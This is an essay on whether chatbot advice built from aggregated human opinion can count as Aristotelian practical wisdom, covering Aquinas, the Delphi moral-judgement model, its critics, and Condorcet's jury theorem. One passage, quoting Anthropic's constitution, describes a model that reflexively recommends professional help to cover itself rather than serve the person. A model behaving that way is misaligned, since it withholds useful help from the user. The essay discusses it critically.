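# Can advice drawn from many people's opinions be wise? AI systems and practical judgement

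## What practical wisdom is, and how a chatbot comes to give advice

Practical wisdom is the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation, for good ends. Aristotle gave the classic account of it in the fourth century BC, calling it *phronesis*, and Thomas Aquinas discussed it in the thirteenth century as prudence. People have usually looked for it in older relatives, friends, priests and doctors. Many now also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models. These are programs that learn from an enormous quantity of human writing to predict the next piece of text. Their developers then adjust them towards the answers people prefer. A common objection is that a system trained this way can only repeat common opinion, and that common opinion is not wisdom. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what practical wisdom requires and on how a chatbot produces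 its answers.

Suppose a woman in her late forties asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to look after her father. He is eighty-one, lives alone two hours away, has fallen twice since the spring and says he does not want help. Her job is secure and comes with a pension, and she doubts that she would find another like it at her age. She is asking for a practical judgement, which is a judgement about what to do here and now. A general rule about what children owe their parents could bear on the matter, as could statistics about falls, but neither would settle it.

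### Aristotle's account

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book VI, defines practical wisdom as "a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". He reaches this definition partly by ruling out science and craft. Science proves things that cannot be otherwise, which nobody deliberates about, whereas the daughter's decision can go either way. The purpose of craft is its product, such as a house or a statue, but good action is its own purpose. Practical wisdom is also broader than expertise in health or money, because it deals with what makes for a good life in general. A financial adviser who works out the cost of the lost pension has therefore answered only part of the daughter's question about what to do.

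General truths are necessary for this kind of judgement but of limited use on their own. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but cannot tell which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. The daughter's general truths are easy to state: parents deserve care, adults may refuse it, and income matters. It is harder for her to work out the particulars, such as whether her father means his "no", how serious the falls were, and whether she would resent him within a year. Aristotle compares the grasp of such facts to perception, as when we see that the figure in front of us is a triangle.

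Aristotle therefore puts great weight on experience. Young people can become good mathematicians, since mathematics is abstract, but nobody expects practical wisdom of them, because particulars become familiar only with time. He also says we should attend to what experienced people tell us even when they cannot prove it, since experience "has given them an eye". *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) takes the remark about the young as support for machine learning, on the grounds that a machine, too, would have to learn from realistic data before it could act well. The parallel is loose, because Aristotle's experienced person has made choices and seen how they turned out, while a language model learns mostly from the written record of other people's choices. One of the main disputes is over how much is lost by learning this way.

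Aristotle also taught that virtue lies in a mean between too much and too little, but the mean need not be the midpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that if ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, it does not follow that he should eat six. Similarly, half-time work is not the right answer for the daughter merely because it lies halfway between resigning and staying. No set of rules, however long, could settle every such problem, although Aristotle holds that a few rules, such as those against murder and theft, have no exceptions. The good person reasons his way to the answer rather than relying on hunches, and he can give his reasons. Others should seek his advice because of this skill.

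The remaining requirement is good ends. Aristotle calls the ability to find means to any given aim cleverness, which wise people and swindlers both need. The daughter might have a brother who expects to inherit their father's house and does not want the money spent on carers. He might persuade her to resign with an accurate account of care fees, train times and her savings, and his reasoning might be sound at every step. For Aristotle, virtue sets the right aim and practical wisdom finds the way to it, so the brother would be clever but not wise. Aristotle thinks that bad character distorts a person's view of the right aim, and he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

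### Deliberating, judging, and judging where the rules fail

Thomas Aquinas, in *Of The Virtues Which Are Connected With Prudence*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, divides practical reasoning into counsel, judgement and command, in that order. Prudence proper is the virtue concerned with command, and three lesser virtues, whose Greek names he takes from Aristotle, serve it at the earlier stages.

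*Euboulia* is the disposition to deliberate well. Before the daughter can decide, she has to find out how much help her father needs, how soon he needs it, and what the options are: unpaid leave, shorter hours, a paid carer on weekdays, an alarm that he wears round his neck, or a move for one of them. Aquinas holds that a person who settles on a wicked means to a good end, such as robbing to give alms, lacks euboulia. The daughter would fail in the same way if she falsely told her father that his doctor insists on a carer. She would also fail if she deliberated until he fell a third time, because good counsel is neither too quick nor too slow.

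*Synesis* is good judgement about particular matters that the ordinary rules cover. The rules that apply here include that an adult of sound mind may turn down help, and that nobody should give up an income that is hard to replace before trying something reversible. If the falls were minor and the father is managing, a person with *synesis* would see that these rules fit, and would tell the daughter to keep her job, visit more often and leave the offer of help open. Aquinas separates this virtue from *euboulia*, or good deliberation, because many people deliberate well and judge badly. They move quickly from one argument to the next but cannot tell which should decide the matter. The distinction is useful for assessing chatbots, since a long and sensible list of options is evidence of good deliberation but not of good judgement.

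*Gnome* is judgement in cases where the ordinary rules fail. Normally one should return what another person has left for safekeeping, but Aquinas says that it would be wrong to return it to an enemy of one's country, and that seeing this requires a principle higher than the rule. The father's refusal may be a case of this kind. Suppose his memory is failing and he no longer recalls the falls. The rule about refusals exists to leave a man in charge of his own life, and following it to the letter could then defeat its purpose. Or suppose he badly wants help and says no only to spare his daughter's career. Then she cannot follow the rule "respect his wishes" until she has worked out what they are. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons treat this ability to know when to break a rule, and what to do instead, as essential to phronesis. They borrow a comparison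 from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse: nice adolescents want to do the right thing, but in an unusual situation they often cannot tell what it is.

The remaining step is command, which an adviser cannot supply. People often judge correctly and then put off acting, or act carelessly, which is why Aquinas thinks that good judgement needs prudence to complete it. Aristotle had already described something close to the adviser's position. His "understanding" (the same word, *synesis*) is the capacity to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters, without giving orders. The chatbot has heard only one side of the story, and it is the daughter who has to act on the answer and live with the result.

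### How the answer comes about

A chatbot's reply to her is the product of several stages, and people's judgements enter at more than one. The longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model's guesses are close to random. Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, over and over across millions of sentences until the guesses improve. The text comes from public web pages and forums, from companies that license material to OpenAI, and from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI filters out material such as hate speech and spam, and increasingly adds text that its own models have written. The result is therefore not a neutral sample of what people think,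 or even of what they write. A model that has learned to continue advice columns and forum threads about ageing parents can also continue the daughter's message, in the voice of a kind friend or of a rude stranger.

Preference training narrows that range. In this later stage, raters, or a model standing in for them, compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that answers like the preferred ones become more likely. OpenAI describes the aim as aligning the model "to human values and preferences". Raters who saw two replies to a question like the daughter's might favour the warmer one, or the one that set out her options more clearly. They would not know her father or learn what happened to him afterwards. They are also a different and much smaller group than the people who wrote the pretraining text. Both stages are forms of aggregation, meaning any procedure that turns many people's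 judgements into one output, but the judgements differ. How a minority view among the raters affects the model depends on the mathematics of the procedure.

Some developers add written instructions. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a long document about the character and values it wants the model to have. Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own responses, so Anthropic does not rely on human feedback alone. According to Anthropic, Claude also uses the document to produce practice conversations and to rank possible answers. Because a text by a handful of named authors helps determine which answers count as better, the finished system is harder to describe as a plain average of opinion.

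Those instructions are surprisingly close to Book VI. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, asks for "practical wisdom" in applying values, and puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theory. One of its examples, which would fit the daughter, is a model that learned always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this did not serve the person. Such a model might come to care more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. An essay in Lawfare calls the document Aristotelian to its core. That is a fair reading of the aim, but it doesn't show that the aim was achieved, and Anthropic itself warns of a gap between its intentions and the model's behaviour. Part of the document is also in tension with Aristotle. Because so many people write to Claude, Anthropic suggests treating a reply as a policy and imagining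 a thousand different users sending the same message. The reply that is best across all those users may be a poor one for this daughter, unless she writes more about her father or the chatbot asks about him.

The company that builds a product on the model can add its own instructions. An employer's staff assistant might run on the same model as a public chatbot but decline to discuss her family.

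The last step is sampling. The model builds its answer one small piece of text at a time, choosing partly by chance among likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. If the daughter asks again tomorrow, the wording, the emphasis and perhaps the recommendation may change. The judgements of many people have shaped which answers are likely, but the system doesn't 
take a poll on whether she should resign, and she sees only one of the likely answers.

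### Three questions about the same advice

Suppose the chatbot tells her to keep the job for now and take two weeks' leave to spend with her father before deciding anything. The question of whether this is good advice has at least three meanings, and people arguing about AI often shift from one to another.

Asking whether the advice is wise may mean asking whether it is right, which depends on the father, the daughter and the job. The recommendation would be no worse if a coin toss had produced it. Aristotle accepts that a person can reach the right act through a faulty argument, but he denies that this is good deliberation.

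Whether an adviser is wise depends on what produces the advice. Aristotle distinguishes people who do just acts from people who are just, since one can do what the law requires unwillingly, out of ignorance, or for some ulterior reason. Berberich and Diepold declined to discuss whether a machine has true morality or only simulates it, and proposed to judge it by its behaviour. This is reasonable for engineers who want machines to behave well, but it doesn't settle whether a machine is wise. Some philosophers, however, hold that only a virtuous adviser can give virtuous advice.

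Even good advice may not make the daughter wiser. Aristotle considers the objection that we don't need practical wisdom of our own if we can obey people who have it, just as we follow a doctor without studying medicine. Part of his reply is that wisdom is worth having for itself. He also holds that a good person must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake. On this view, the daughter could follow excellent advice for years and be no better at deciding. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a user would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. It is much less clear that the daughter would want to hand over the question of how to treat her father. A worse answer might even help her more, if working out what was wrong with it made her notice that she had never asked him what he is afraid of.

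### What people think and what is right

A survey might find that most adults in her country believe grown children should look after their parents. That is a descriptive claim about what a particular population thinks. "She should look after her father" is a normative claim about what is right, and it could be wrong even if the survey is accurate, because she might be right to stay at work. Pretraining and preference training draw largely on descriptive facts, namely what people have written and which answers raters chose. Yet the chatbot gives normative advice when it tells her to talk to him first and not to resign yet.

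Groff and Symons discuss Sparrow, an early chatbot from DeepMind. Its developers wanted it to avoid conspiracy theories but did not define the term. They trained it on many examples of what people commonly take to be conspiracy theories, and it avoided answers that resembled them. Sparrow therefore followed people's judgements about what counts as a conspiracy theory, which are usually but not always correct. Today's models are far more capable, but capability alone does not give a model a standard for telling whether such judgements are correct.

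The chatbot's advice can still be right, because what people think can be evidence of what is right. Aristotle uses such evidence when he begins his account of practical wisdom by asking whom we credit with it, and he mentions Pericles, the Athenian statesman. For him, common opinion helps to identify the wise, whose judgement then carries special authority. Pretraining, by contrast, takes in the writing of the wise along with everyone else's, and next-word prediction by itself rewards a good imitation of either.

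## The objection that an average of opinions is not wisdom

Written out as an argument, the objection that chatbots only repeat common opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a model advises someone what to do, its advice tracks what most people in its data think.
2. What most people think is not reliably what a practically wise person would advise.
3. Therefore the model's advice is not reliably what a practically wise person would advise.

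The argument is strong partly because its claim is modest. Its proponents can accept that most people are often right, and that a model can answer new questions as long as the answers follow the old pattern. They can also explain the model's successes without calling it wise. If the advice tracks majority opinion, it is right only when most people happen to be right, and the model would still have given the majority's answer if they had been wrong.

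The first premise is empirical. To test it, researchers have to choose a population (the people who wrote the pretraining text, the raters, or the adults of some country), find out what most of its members think, and compare that with the model's advice. The second premise is mainly philosophical. There are historical cases in which most people believed something terrible, but calling those beliefs errors requires a standard of good advice that doesn't depend on how many people agree.

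### Delphi, a model trained on moral judgements

The first detailed dispute over this argument concerned Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed a short description of an act and got a short verdict. The verdict for "ignoring a phone call from my friend" was "it's rude", but it was "it's okay" when the call came during working hours.

To build Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) further trained an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million examples, a collection they named the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most of the examples come from an earlier dataset called Social Chemistry, which draws everyday situations from two Reddit forums, a set of short stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. Paid online workers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for instance that it is rude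 to run the blender at five in the morning. Smaller datasets contributed stories with a moral and an immoral action, social media posts that workers had checked for offensive content, and short scenarios with clear answers. The scenarios were chosen to leave out divisive questions such as mercy killing, so some of the data covers matters on which people already agreed.

The figure of 1.7 million overstates how much opinion the workers supplied. Social Chemistry holds about 292,000 rules of thumb, yet it accounts for more than 970,000 examples in one format alone. The researchers created the extra examples by adding different amounts of context to the same act, turning statements into questions, and reversing judgements to produce false statements for the model to reject.

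Delphi handled three formats of question:

| Format | Examples in the data | Sample input | Delphi's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 1,164,810 | "killing a bear to save your child" | "It's okay" |
| Yes/no | 477,514 | "we should not pay women and men equally" | "No, we should" |
| Relative | 28,296 | "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", compared with "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger" | The first is more acceptable |

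Jiang and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model could learn from examples how circumstances change a moral judgement. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 presenting many people with many cases and looking for patterns in their verdicts. They preferred this to writing principles into the system for two reasons. AI systems handled conflicts between principles badly, such as those that arise when somebody lies to protect a loved one's feelings. People also disagree about which principles are correct, and the researchers did not think scientists alone should choose them.

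Delphi's makers tested it on 1,000 examples that it had not seen in training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi scored 92.8%, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. These scores measure agreement with crowdworkers, so the first premise of the objection comes close to describing what Delphi's makers were trying to achieve.

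The public mostly noticed the failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi's website, which added a disclaimer within days. Delphi judged spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay", but spending $15 billion "wasteful". Jiang and colleagues themselves report that it judged "performing genocide if it creates jobs" "okay", and practising the drums fine at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. These examples badly damaged Delphi's reputation, but they don't support the objection. Hardly anyone believes that job creation excuses genocide. In such cases Delphi failed to match majority opinion, and the objection is about models that match it well.

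### The critique by Talat and colleagues

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model that learns ethical judgments from text would be unsafe at any level of accuracy, so they spend little time on embarrassing outputs.

Talat and colleagues begin with how such a model learns. Its training data are pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and somebody's judgement *j* about it. They presume that training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*), or something like it, where *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability that the model assigns to the judgement. Suppose 100 workers judge the same act, and 70 write "it's rude" while 30 write "it's okay". A model that gives "it's rude" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of about 1.39 (using natural logarithms), because the 30 "it's okay" judgements, to which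 it gives a probability of only 0.01, add a great deal to the sum. A model that gives "it's rude" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the model towards the split that a poll would find. The critics conclude that, at best, the model mimics the particular population that supplied the data, at the time they supplied it.

Users of the website did not see any split. If a system shows only the likeliest judgement, it reports the view of the 70 workers, "it's rude", and omits the view of the other 30. This is more like majority voting than averaging, since "rude" and "okay" have no midpoint.

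The population was also narrow. Where the source datasets report who the workers were, most were white and American. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of the critique, the critics added that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, and that Delphi's makers offered no evidence for calling the workers' backgrounds diverse. They also complained that the data mix morality with other things. For example, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is a point about health. This complaint matters less for practical advice than for moral theory, because the daughter's question involves her pension and her father's balance as well as her duties. But an adviser who cannot tell these considerations apart will have trouble weighing them.

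Talat and colleagues next argue that the variety of opinion which is useful in a description becomes a contradiction in a set of prescriptions. If 70 people think the daughter should resign and 30 think she should stay, a researcher who is describing opinion can record both views. An adviser can't recommend both, because the daughter can't follow both. The critics also deny that Delphi merely described opinion, because to output "it's rude" is to tell someone how to behave, whatever its makers intended. In the first version of the critique, they note that Delphi's makers had marked the outputs that three of them considered approximately correct. One of these was that pregnant women should not drink coffee, a question on which medical opinion is divided.

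In a well-known contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues reply that it is a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a single weight that anyone can check and morality has no such answer. Defenders of aggregation dispute this, since a question may have a right answer even if no instrument can measure it. The critics also rely on some moral answers being better than others, because they go on to argue that majorities have been wrong. Their objection is best read as one about checking, since nobody can measure afterwards how close a crowd's moral judgement came to the right answer.

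Their main example of majority error is prejudice against the Roma, which is common in much of Europe and the majority view in some areas. A model trained on judgements from there could absorb it. They also mention the institutional defence of slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth, and expect later generations to judge some of our views as harshly. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief may be so universal in one age that only great genius and courage could escape it, and seem absurd in the next.

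Such beliefs change because some people dissent and persuade others. The critics think a model built from existing judgements leaves this process out. The model fixes opinion at one moment, and users cannot see which norms it applies or challenge them. The workers who supplied the judgements have no control over how they are used, so users have nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part.

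### The reply from Delphi's makers

Jiang and colleagues answered the critique in a revision of their paper, arguing mainly that Delphi only describes what people think. They compare it with the World Values Survey, whose researchers have collected moral views since 1981 and published the dominant answers by country without endorsing them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A reader of the survey can see that an answer is a survey result and which country it comes from. A visitor to Delphi saw "it's rude" and a sensible warning not to use the output as advice, but the warning did not present the verdict as a report of American crowdworkers' opinions.

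Jiang and colleagues have a stronger reply on disagreement. They argue that a finished moral theory must be consistent but can be built from judgements that conflict. Moral philosophers commonly start with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistency by revising both the intuitions and the principles, a method known as reflective equilibrium. Conflicting data are therefore no obstacle in principle. However, Jiang and colleagues grant that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in this way. Their reply defends varied opinions as a starting point, but critics can still object that Delphi issued verdicts without first resolving the conflicts among those opinions.

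Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concede more in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Their summary says the system predicts "the moral judgements of US participants". They acknowledge that the crowdworkers were mainly educated, white and American, that they could not avoid making some value-laden choices themselves, and that a model which generalises from crowdsourced judgements is vulnerable to the prejudices the crowd shares. They write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions.

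They also measured the problem by pairing 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counting every disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall, about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. Poor and homeless people were among the worst affected. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the original errors may reflect how the world is rather than how the workers thought it should be.

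Rawls had anticipated this problem, and by 1971 he held that ethics must "work from both ends", using principles of justice to correct common judgements and vice versa. Jiang and colleagues tried this by combining Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions of the sort Delphi had got wrong, and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. By adding rules to correct the crowd, Jiang and colleagues come close to granting the objection's second premise, but they do not accept that the project was misconceived. They point to evidence of moral agreement across societies and leave open whether a better system might one day give people ethical advice.

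### What past moral error proves

Slavery and the treatment of the Roma show that widely accepted views can be badly wrong. They do not show that a single adviser would give better advice, because individual advisers lived in the same societies and mostly shared the same views. Aristotle, who supplies the account of practical wisdom used here, argued in his *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. Mill's remark also counts against relying on a single adviser. If only genius and courage could free someone from the common belief, anyone who asked a friend or a priest rather than relying on common opinion would usually have heard the same belief.

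Suppose a population divides 70 to 30 on each of ten moral questions, and the majority is right about eight of them. A person who always follows the majority gets eight right. A person who follows one randomly chosen member each time can expect to get 6.2 right (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2). With splits like these, the majority beats the random adviser whenever it is right about more than half the questions, and does worse when it is right about fewer than half. We can't tell which is better from the majority's two failures alone, because we also need to know how many questions there were.

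People don't choose advisers at random. The daughter would sooner ask an aunt who nursed her own mother than a stranger, and Aristotle's remarks about experience suggest that she should. But the objection then also assumes that people can recognise a wiser adviser when they need one. They may fail to, as slaveholders also consulted people they considered wise.

The calculation also treats all errors as equal, even though one of the two failures might be slavery. Moral errors don't seem to be random, either. The accepted view in a slave society was the view of free people, and a poll that included the enslaved would have had a different result. The Roma are a minority in every European country, so they would be outnumbered in a vote on how to treat them. A Roma adviser would probably be a better guide on that question than the majority. The figures for poor and homeless people in the human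 rights test fit this pattern, though they come from one system and Delphi also made some errors about the rich.

The historical argument is therefore most convincing as the narrower claim that common opinion is least trustworthy about people whom the majority leaves out or outvotes. The daughter could face a mild version of this problem. If most people expect daughters rather than sons to look after ageing parents, advice that follows their opinion might never raise the question of what her brother will do.

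The comparison with single advisers does less to weaken the point about dissent. A model trained on the common judgements of 1850 would have kept giving them until somebody retrained it, and if it followed the majority, it would have changed its answer on slavery only after the abolitionists had persuaded most people. An individual can change his mind sooner, when he hears a good reason. This slowness is a serious defect in a moral authority, but it matters less for the many questions that do not depend on society changing its mind, such as whether to try two weeks' leave before resigning.

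### From Delphi to present chatbots

The first premise hardly needs defending for Delphi, but it needs evidence for present chatbots. Delphi learned from brief verdicts, while a chatbot's pretraining text also contains arguments, including those of abolitionists whose neighbours despised them. Raters compare whole replies, and may prefer one that sets out the considerations fairly to one that simply agrees with the rater. Written instructions like Anthropic's come from a few authors. Each of these influences could move a chatbot's advice away from majority opinion, or towards the opinion of some smaller group, and only tests of the advice chatbots give can show how far.

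GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released in 2023, matched the crowdworkers' judgements 79.5% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Delphi. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that general training does not fully equip a model to predict human moral judgement. The gap suggests that a general model's judgements can differ from those of a particular crowd, but GPT-4 could have scored lower because it misunderstood the questions, followed a different crowd, or sometimes judged better than the workers did.

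Other parts of the critique apply to chatbots even if the first premise is false. "Keep the job for now" is a prescription, however it was produced. Talat and colleagues prefer systems that help people make decisions to ones that make moral judgements for them. A chatbot can do both in the same conversation, listing the daughter's options in one paragraph and choosing among them in the next.

A chatbot also offers some of the debate that Delphi lacked. The daughter can ask for its reasons, object that it has ignored her brother, or request the best case for resigning. This partly meets the complaint that users cannot contest the answer. But the exchange is private, unlike the public arguments that change a society's views. Her objections may improve the reply she gets, but they won't change the model her neighbour uses unless the developer later trains on the conversation.

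## The view that many judgements together can be better than one

Defenders of aggregation claim that, under certain conditions, combining many people's judgements gives the right answer more often than any one of those people would, though they accept that crowds can be wrong. If practical judgement meets these conditions, a chatbot that learned from millions of ordinary writers could give better advice than most of them would, and perhaps better than the best of them.

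### Aristotle on the many and on reputable opinions

Aristotle made an early case for this view in the *Politics*, Book III, chapter 11, where he asks whether the many or a few excellent men should be in charge. He suggests that people who are unremarkable individually may be better when they come together, just as a dinner to which many contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. Each has some share of virtue and practical wisdom (*phronesis*), and together they resemble one person with many feet, hands and senses. He thinks the many are good judges of music and poetry because different people notice different parts, and between them they cover the whole.

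In Aristotle's comparison, guests bring different dishes to a shared dinner, and the group benefits from what each person adds rather than from mistakes cancelling out. The daughter deciding whether to leave her job to care for her father might hear from a nurse who knows what two falls can mean at eighty-one, a colleague who knows how the pension scheme treats unpaid leave, and an aunt who remembers what it was like to live with a parent again. Aristotle also says that a guest judges a dinner better than the cook does. Similarly, the people who have to live with a decision may judge it better than a specialist.

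Aristotle doubts that the argument holds for every crowd, and he would let ordinary citizens elect officials and hold them to account, but not serve in the highest offices. His crowd also meets, so its members can hear one another before they decide, whereas most of the people whose writing is used to train a language model have never communicated with each other.

Aristotle's method of starting from *endoxa*, or reputable opinions, seems to further support learning from what people think. In the *Topics* he defines these as opinions accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise (all of them, most of them, or the best known). In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, when discussing why people act against their own better judgement, he says that a philosopher should set out the opinions, work through the difficulties they raise, and try to save all of them or, failing that, the greater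 number and the most authoritative.

Frede (2012), in *The Endoxon Mystique*, counts seven entries on Aristotle's list of opinions in Book VII. Some contain contradictory positions, others need correction, and only two stand unchanged. One of these is that a weak-willed person abandons his own reasoning. Aristotle gives most of his attention to a view that is not on the list, Socrates' denial that anyone ever acts against his better judgement. Aristotle treats the fact that most people believe something as a reason to consider it, but he accepts it only if it withstands the objections.

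Scholars disagree about how widely Aristotle used this method. Richard Kraut treats it as his general way of testing ethical claims, and counts the views of ordinary people among the endoxa. Frede replies that no other passage follows the procedure so closely, and that Aristotle did not arrive at his account of practical wisdom this way. In the *Topics*, endoxa are premises for a debating exercise that each side tries to win, so they must be plausible but need not be true. She also finds no sign in Book VII of the respect for the many that Aristotle shows in the *Politics*. If Frede is right, endoxa give little support for treating common opinion as a source of moral knowledge.

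Even on Kraut's reading, the opinions are only material to work on. "Children should look after their parents", "don't give up a good pension" and "a grown man may refuse help" are all reputable opinions, but they conflict in the daughter's case, and somebody still has to work out which should give way.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published an argument in 1785 that needs no sifting, only counting. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

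P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* members are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

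Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a small gain over one judge. With 101 judges the gain is large:

| Judges | Each right with probability 0.6 | Each right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
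| 3, independent | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 101, independent | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |
| 101, all copying one of their number | 0.6 | 0.4 |

By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of a large group is almost always wrong, and the daughter would do better to ask one of them at random. If all of them copy one source, the other hundred opinions add no information to the first.

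Partial copying does nearly as much damage. In one model in the literature, each follower copies an opinion leader's view with some probability. If everyone's own judgement is right 60% of the time and each follower copies the leader half the time, a majority of three judges is right with probability 0.612, so most of the small gain over a single judge is lost. With 101 judges the probability is 0.600, because the half who copy nearly always decide the vote, whether the leader is right or wrong.

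### Whether moral judges meet the conditions

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other, but it does not make their judgements independent. People who have never met can make the same mistake if the same thing misled them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence, concepts and surroundings, such as a hot or noisy room. All 101 judges of the daughter's case would read the same message from her. If she left out that her father's memory is failing, because she has not yet admitted it to herself, none of them would know.

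Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, have proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. They let each judge's accuracy vary with the circumstances and require only that it tends to be above one half. It must be 0.55 at least as often as 0.45, 0.7 at least as often as 0.3, and so on. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. The limit is the share of cases in which the circumstances make each judge more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which each judge is equally likely to be right or wrong.

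Suppose that people answer four-fifths of moral questions about family duty with 70% accuracy, but share a prejudice that lowers their accuracy to 30% on the remaining fifth. One person picked at random is then right 62% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The majority view in a very large group is right on about 80% of the questions, but it is wrong on almost all of those affected by the prejudice, where a single person would be right 30% of the time. The historical cases of slavery and prejudice against the Roma seem to fit this pattern.

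Condorcet's full result would hold if judges were both independent and competent in the same circumstances, but securing independence makes competence harder to secure. To make independence believable, we have to hold fixed everything that influenced the judges in common, including the evidence they saw and the assumptions they grew up with. Some of the situations we hold fixed will then be misleading, and most people will judge wrongly in them.

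Discussion makes people's judgements more alike, because they share their sources. It may also make those judgements more accurate, because each person learns what the others know. The nurse, the colleague and the aunt would probably advise the daughter better after talking for an hour than by voting separately, even though separate votes would be more independent. However, discussion can also spread a bad argument or let a confident person with poor judgement dominate the group.

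Competence is harder to judge, because nobody knows how often people are right about moral questions. But people do not always need to be right more than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that when there are more than two options, the most popular one is almost certain to be correct in a large enough group, provided that each person is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If 40% of people would choose the best of three plans for the daughter and 30% would choose each of the others, the best plan would almost certainly win a large vote, even though most people did not choose it.

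In another way, the requirement is stricter, because good practical advice is often very specific. The best plan may be for her to work four days a week until March, pay a carer for the fifth, and ask her brother to take the weekends. People who could tell that she shouldn't resign tomorrow might not recognise that plan as the best one. The encyclopedia's example is a climate panel, which may easily see that the temperature will rise but not that it will rise by 2.3 degrees.

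The daughter might do better to rely on one good judge than on a small group. If her aunt is right 80% of the time, adding two friends who are each right 60% of the time and going with the majority lowers the accuracy to 74.4%. A majority of 101 such friends would be much more accurate than the aunt if their judgements were independent. In practice, the daughter doesn't know these numbers. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people judge better than others, but argues that we can't identify them with enough certainty to justify putting them in charge of everybody else. He is writing about government, and the daughter doesn't need that much certainty to call her aunt. A developer choosing whose judgements will shape advice to millions of people is closer to the case he had in mind.

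### Whether there has to be a right answer

The theorem requires a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. If the right thing to do were whatever the majority chose, the majority could not be wrong and the theorem would be trivial. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem doesn't require moral realism, the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks. Someone who believes that societies construct their moral norms can also use it, as long as the society had settled the norm before the vote.

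If the standard for a correct judgement is whatever norms a society already accepts, then people in a slave society could vote that slavery was permitted and be correct.

Talat and colleagues called it a category error to compare moral judgement with guessing the weight of an ox. Part of this objection fails, because a question can have a right answer that nobody can check. A jury may never learn whether the man it convicted of burglary was guilty, but he either did it or he didn't. The daughter's question may have an answer of this kind.

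The rest of the objection still holds. The average of many guesses approaches the true weight only if the guesses are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on the whole. If everyone at the fair tends to guess a hundred pounds too heavy, the average of a million guesses will be a hundred pounds too heavy. We can discover this error by weighing the ox, but we often can't tell whether a crowd of moral judges belongs in the 0.6 column of the table or the 0.4 column. Defenders of aggregation can reasonably say that people must be fairly good judges of everyday conduct, or they could hardly live together, but this gives little reason to trust their judgements about the treatment of outsiders.

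### How a model can beat the people it imitates

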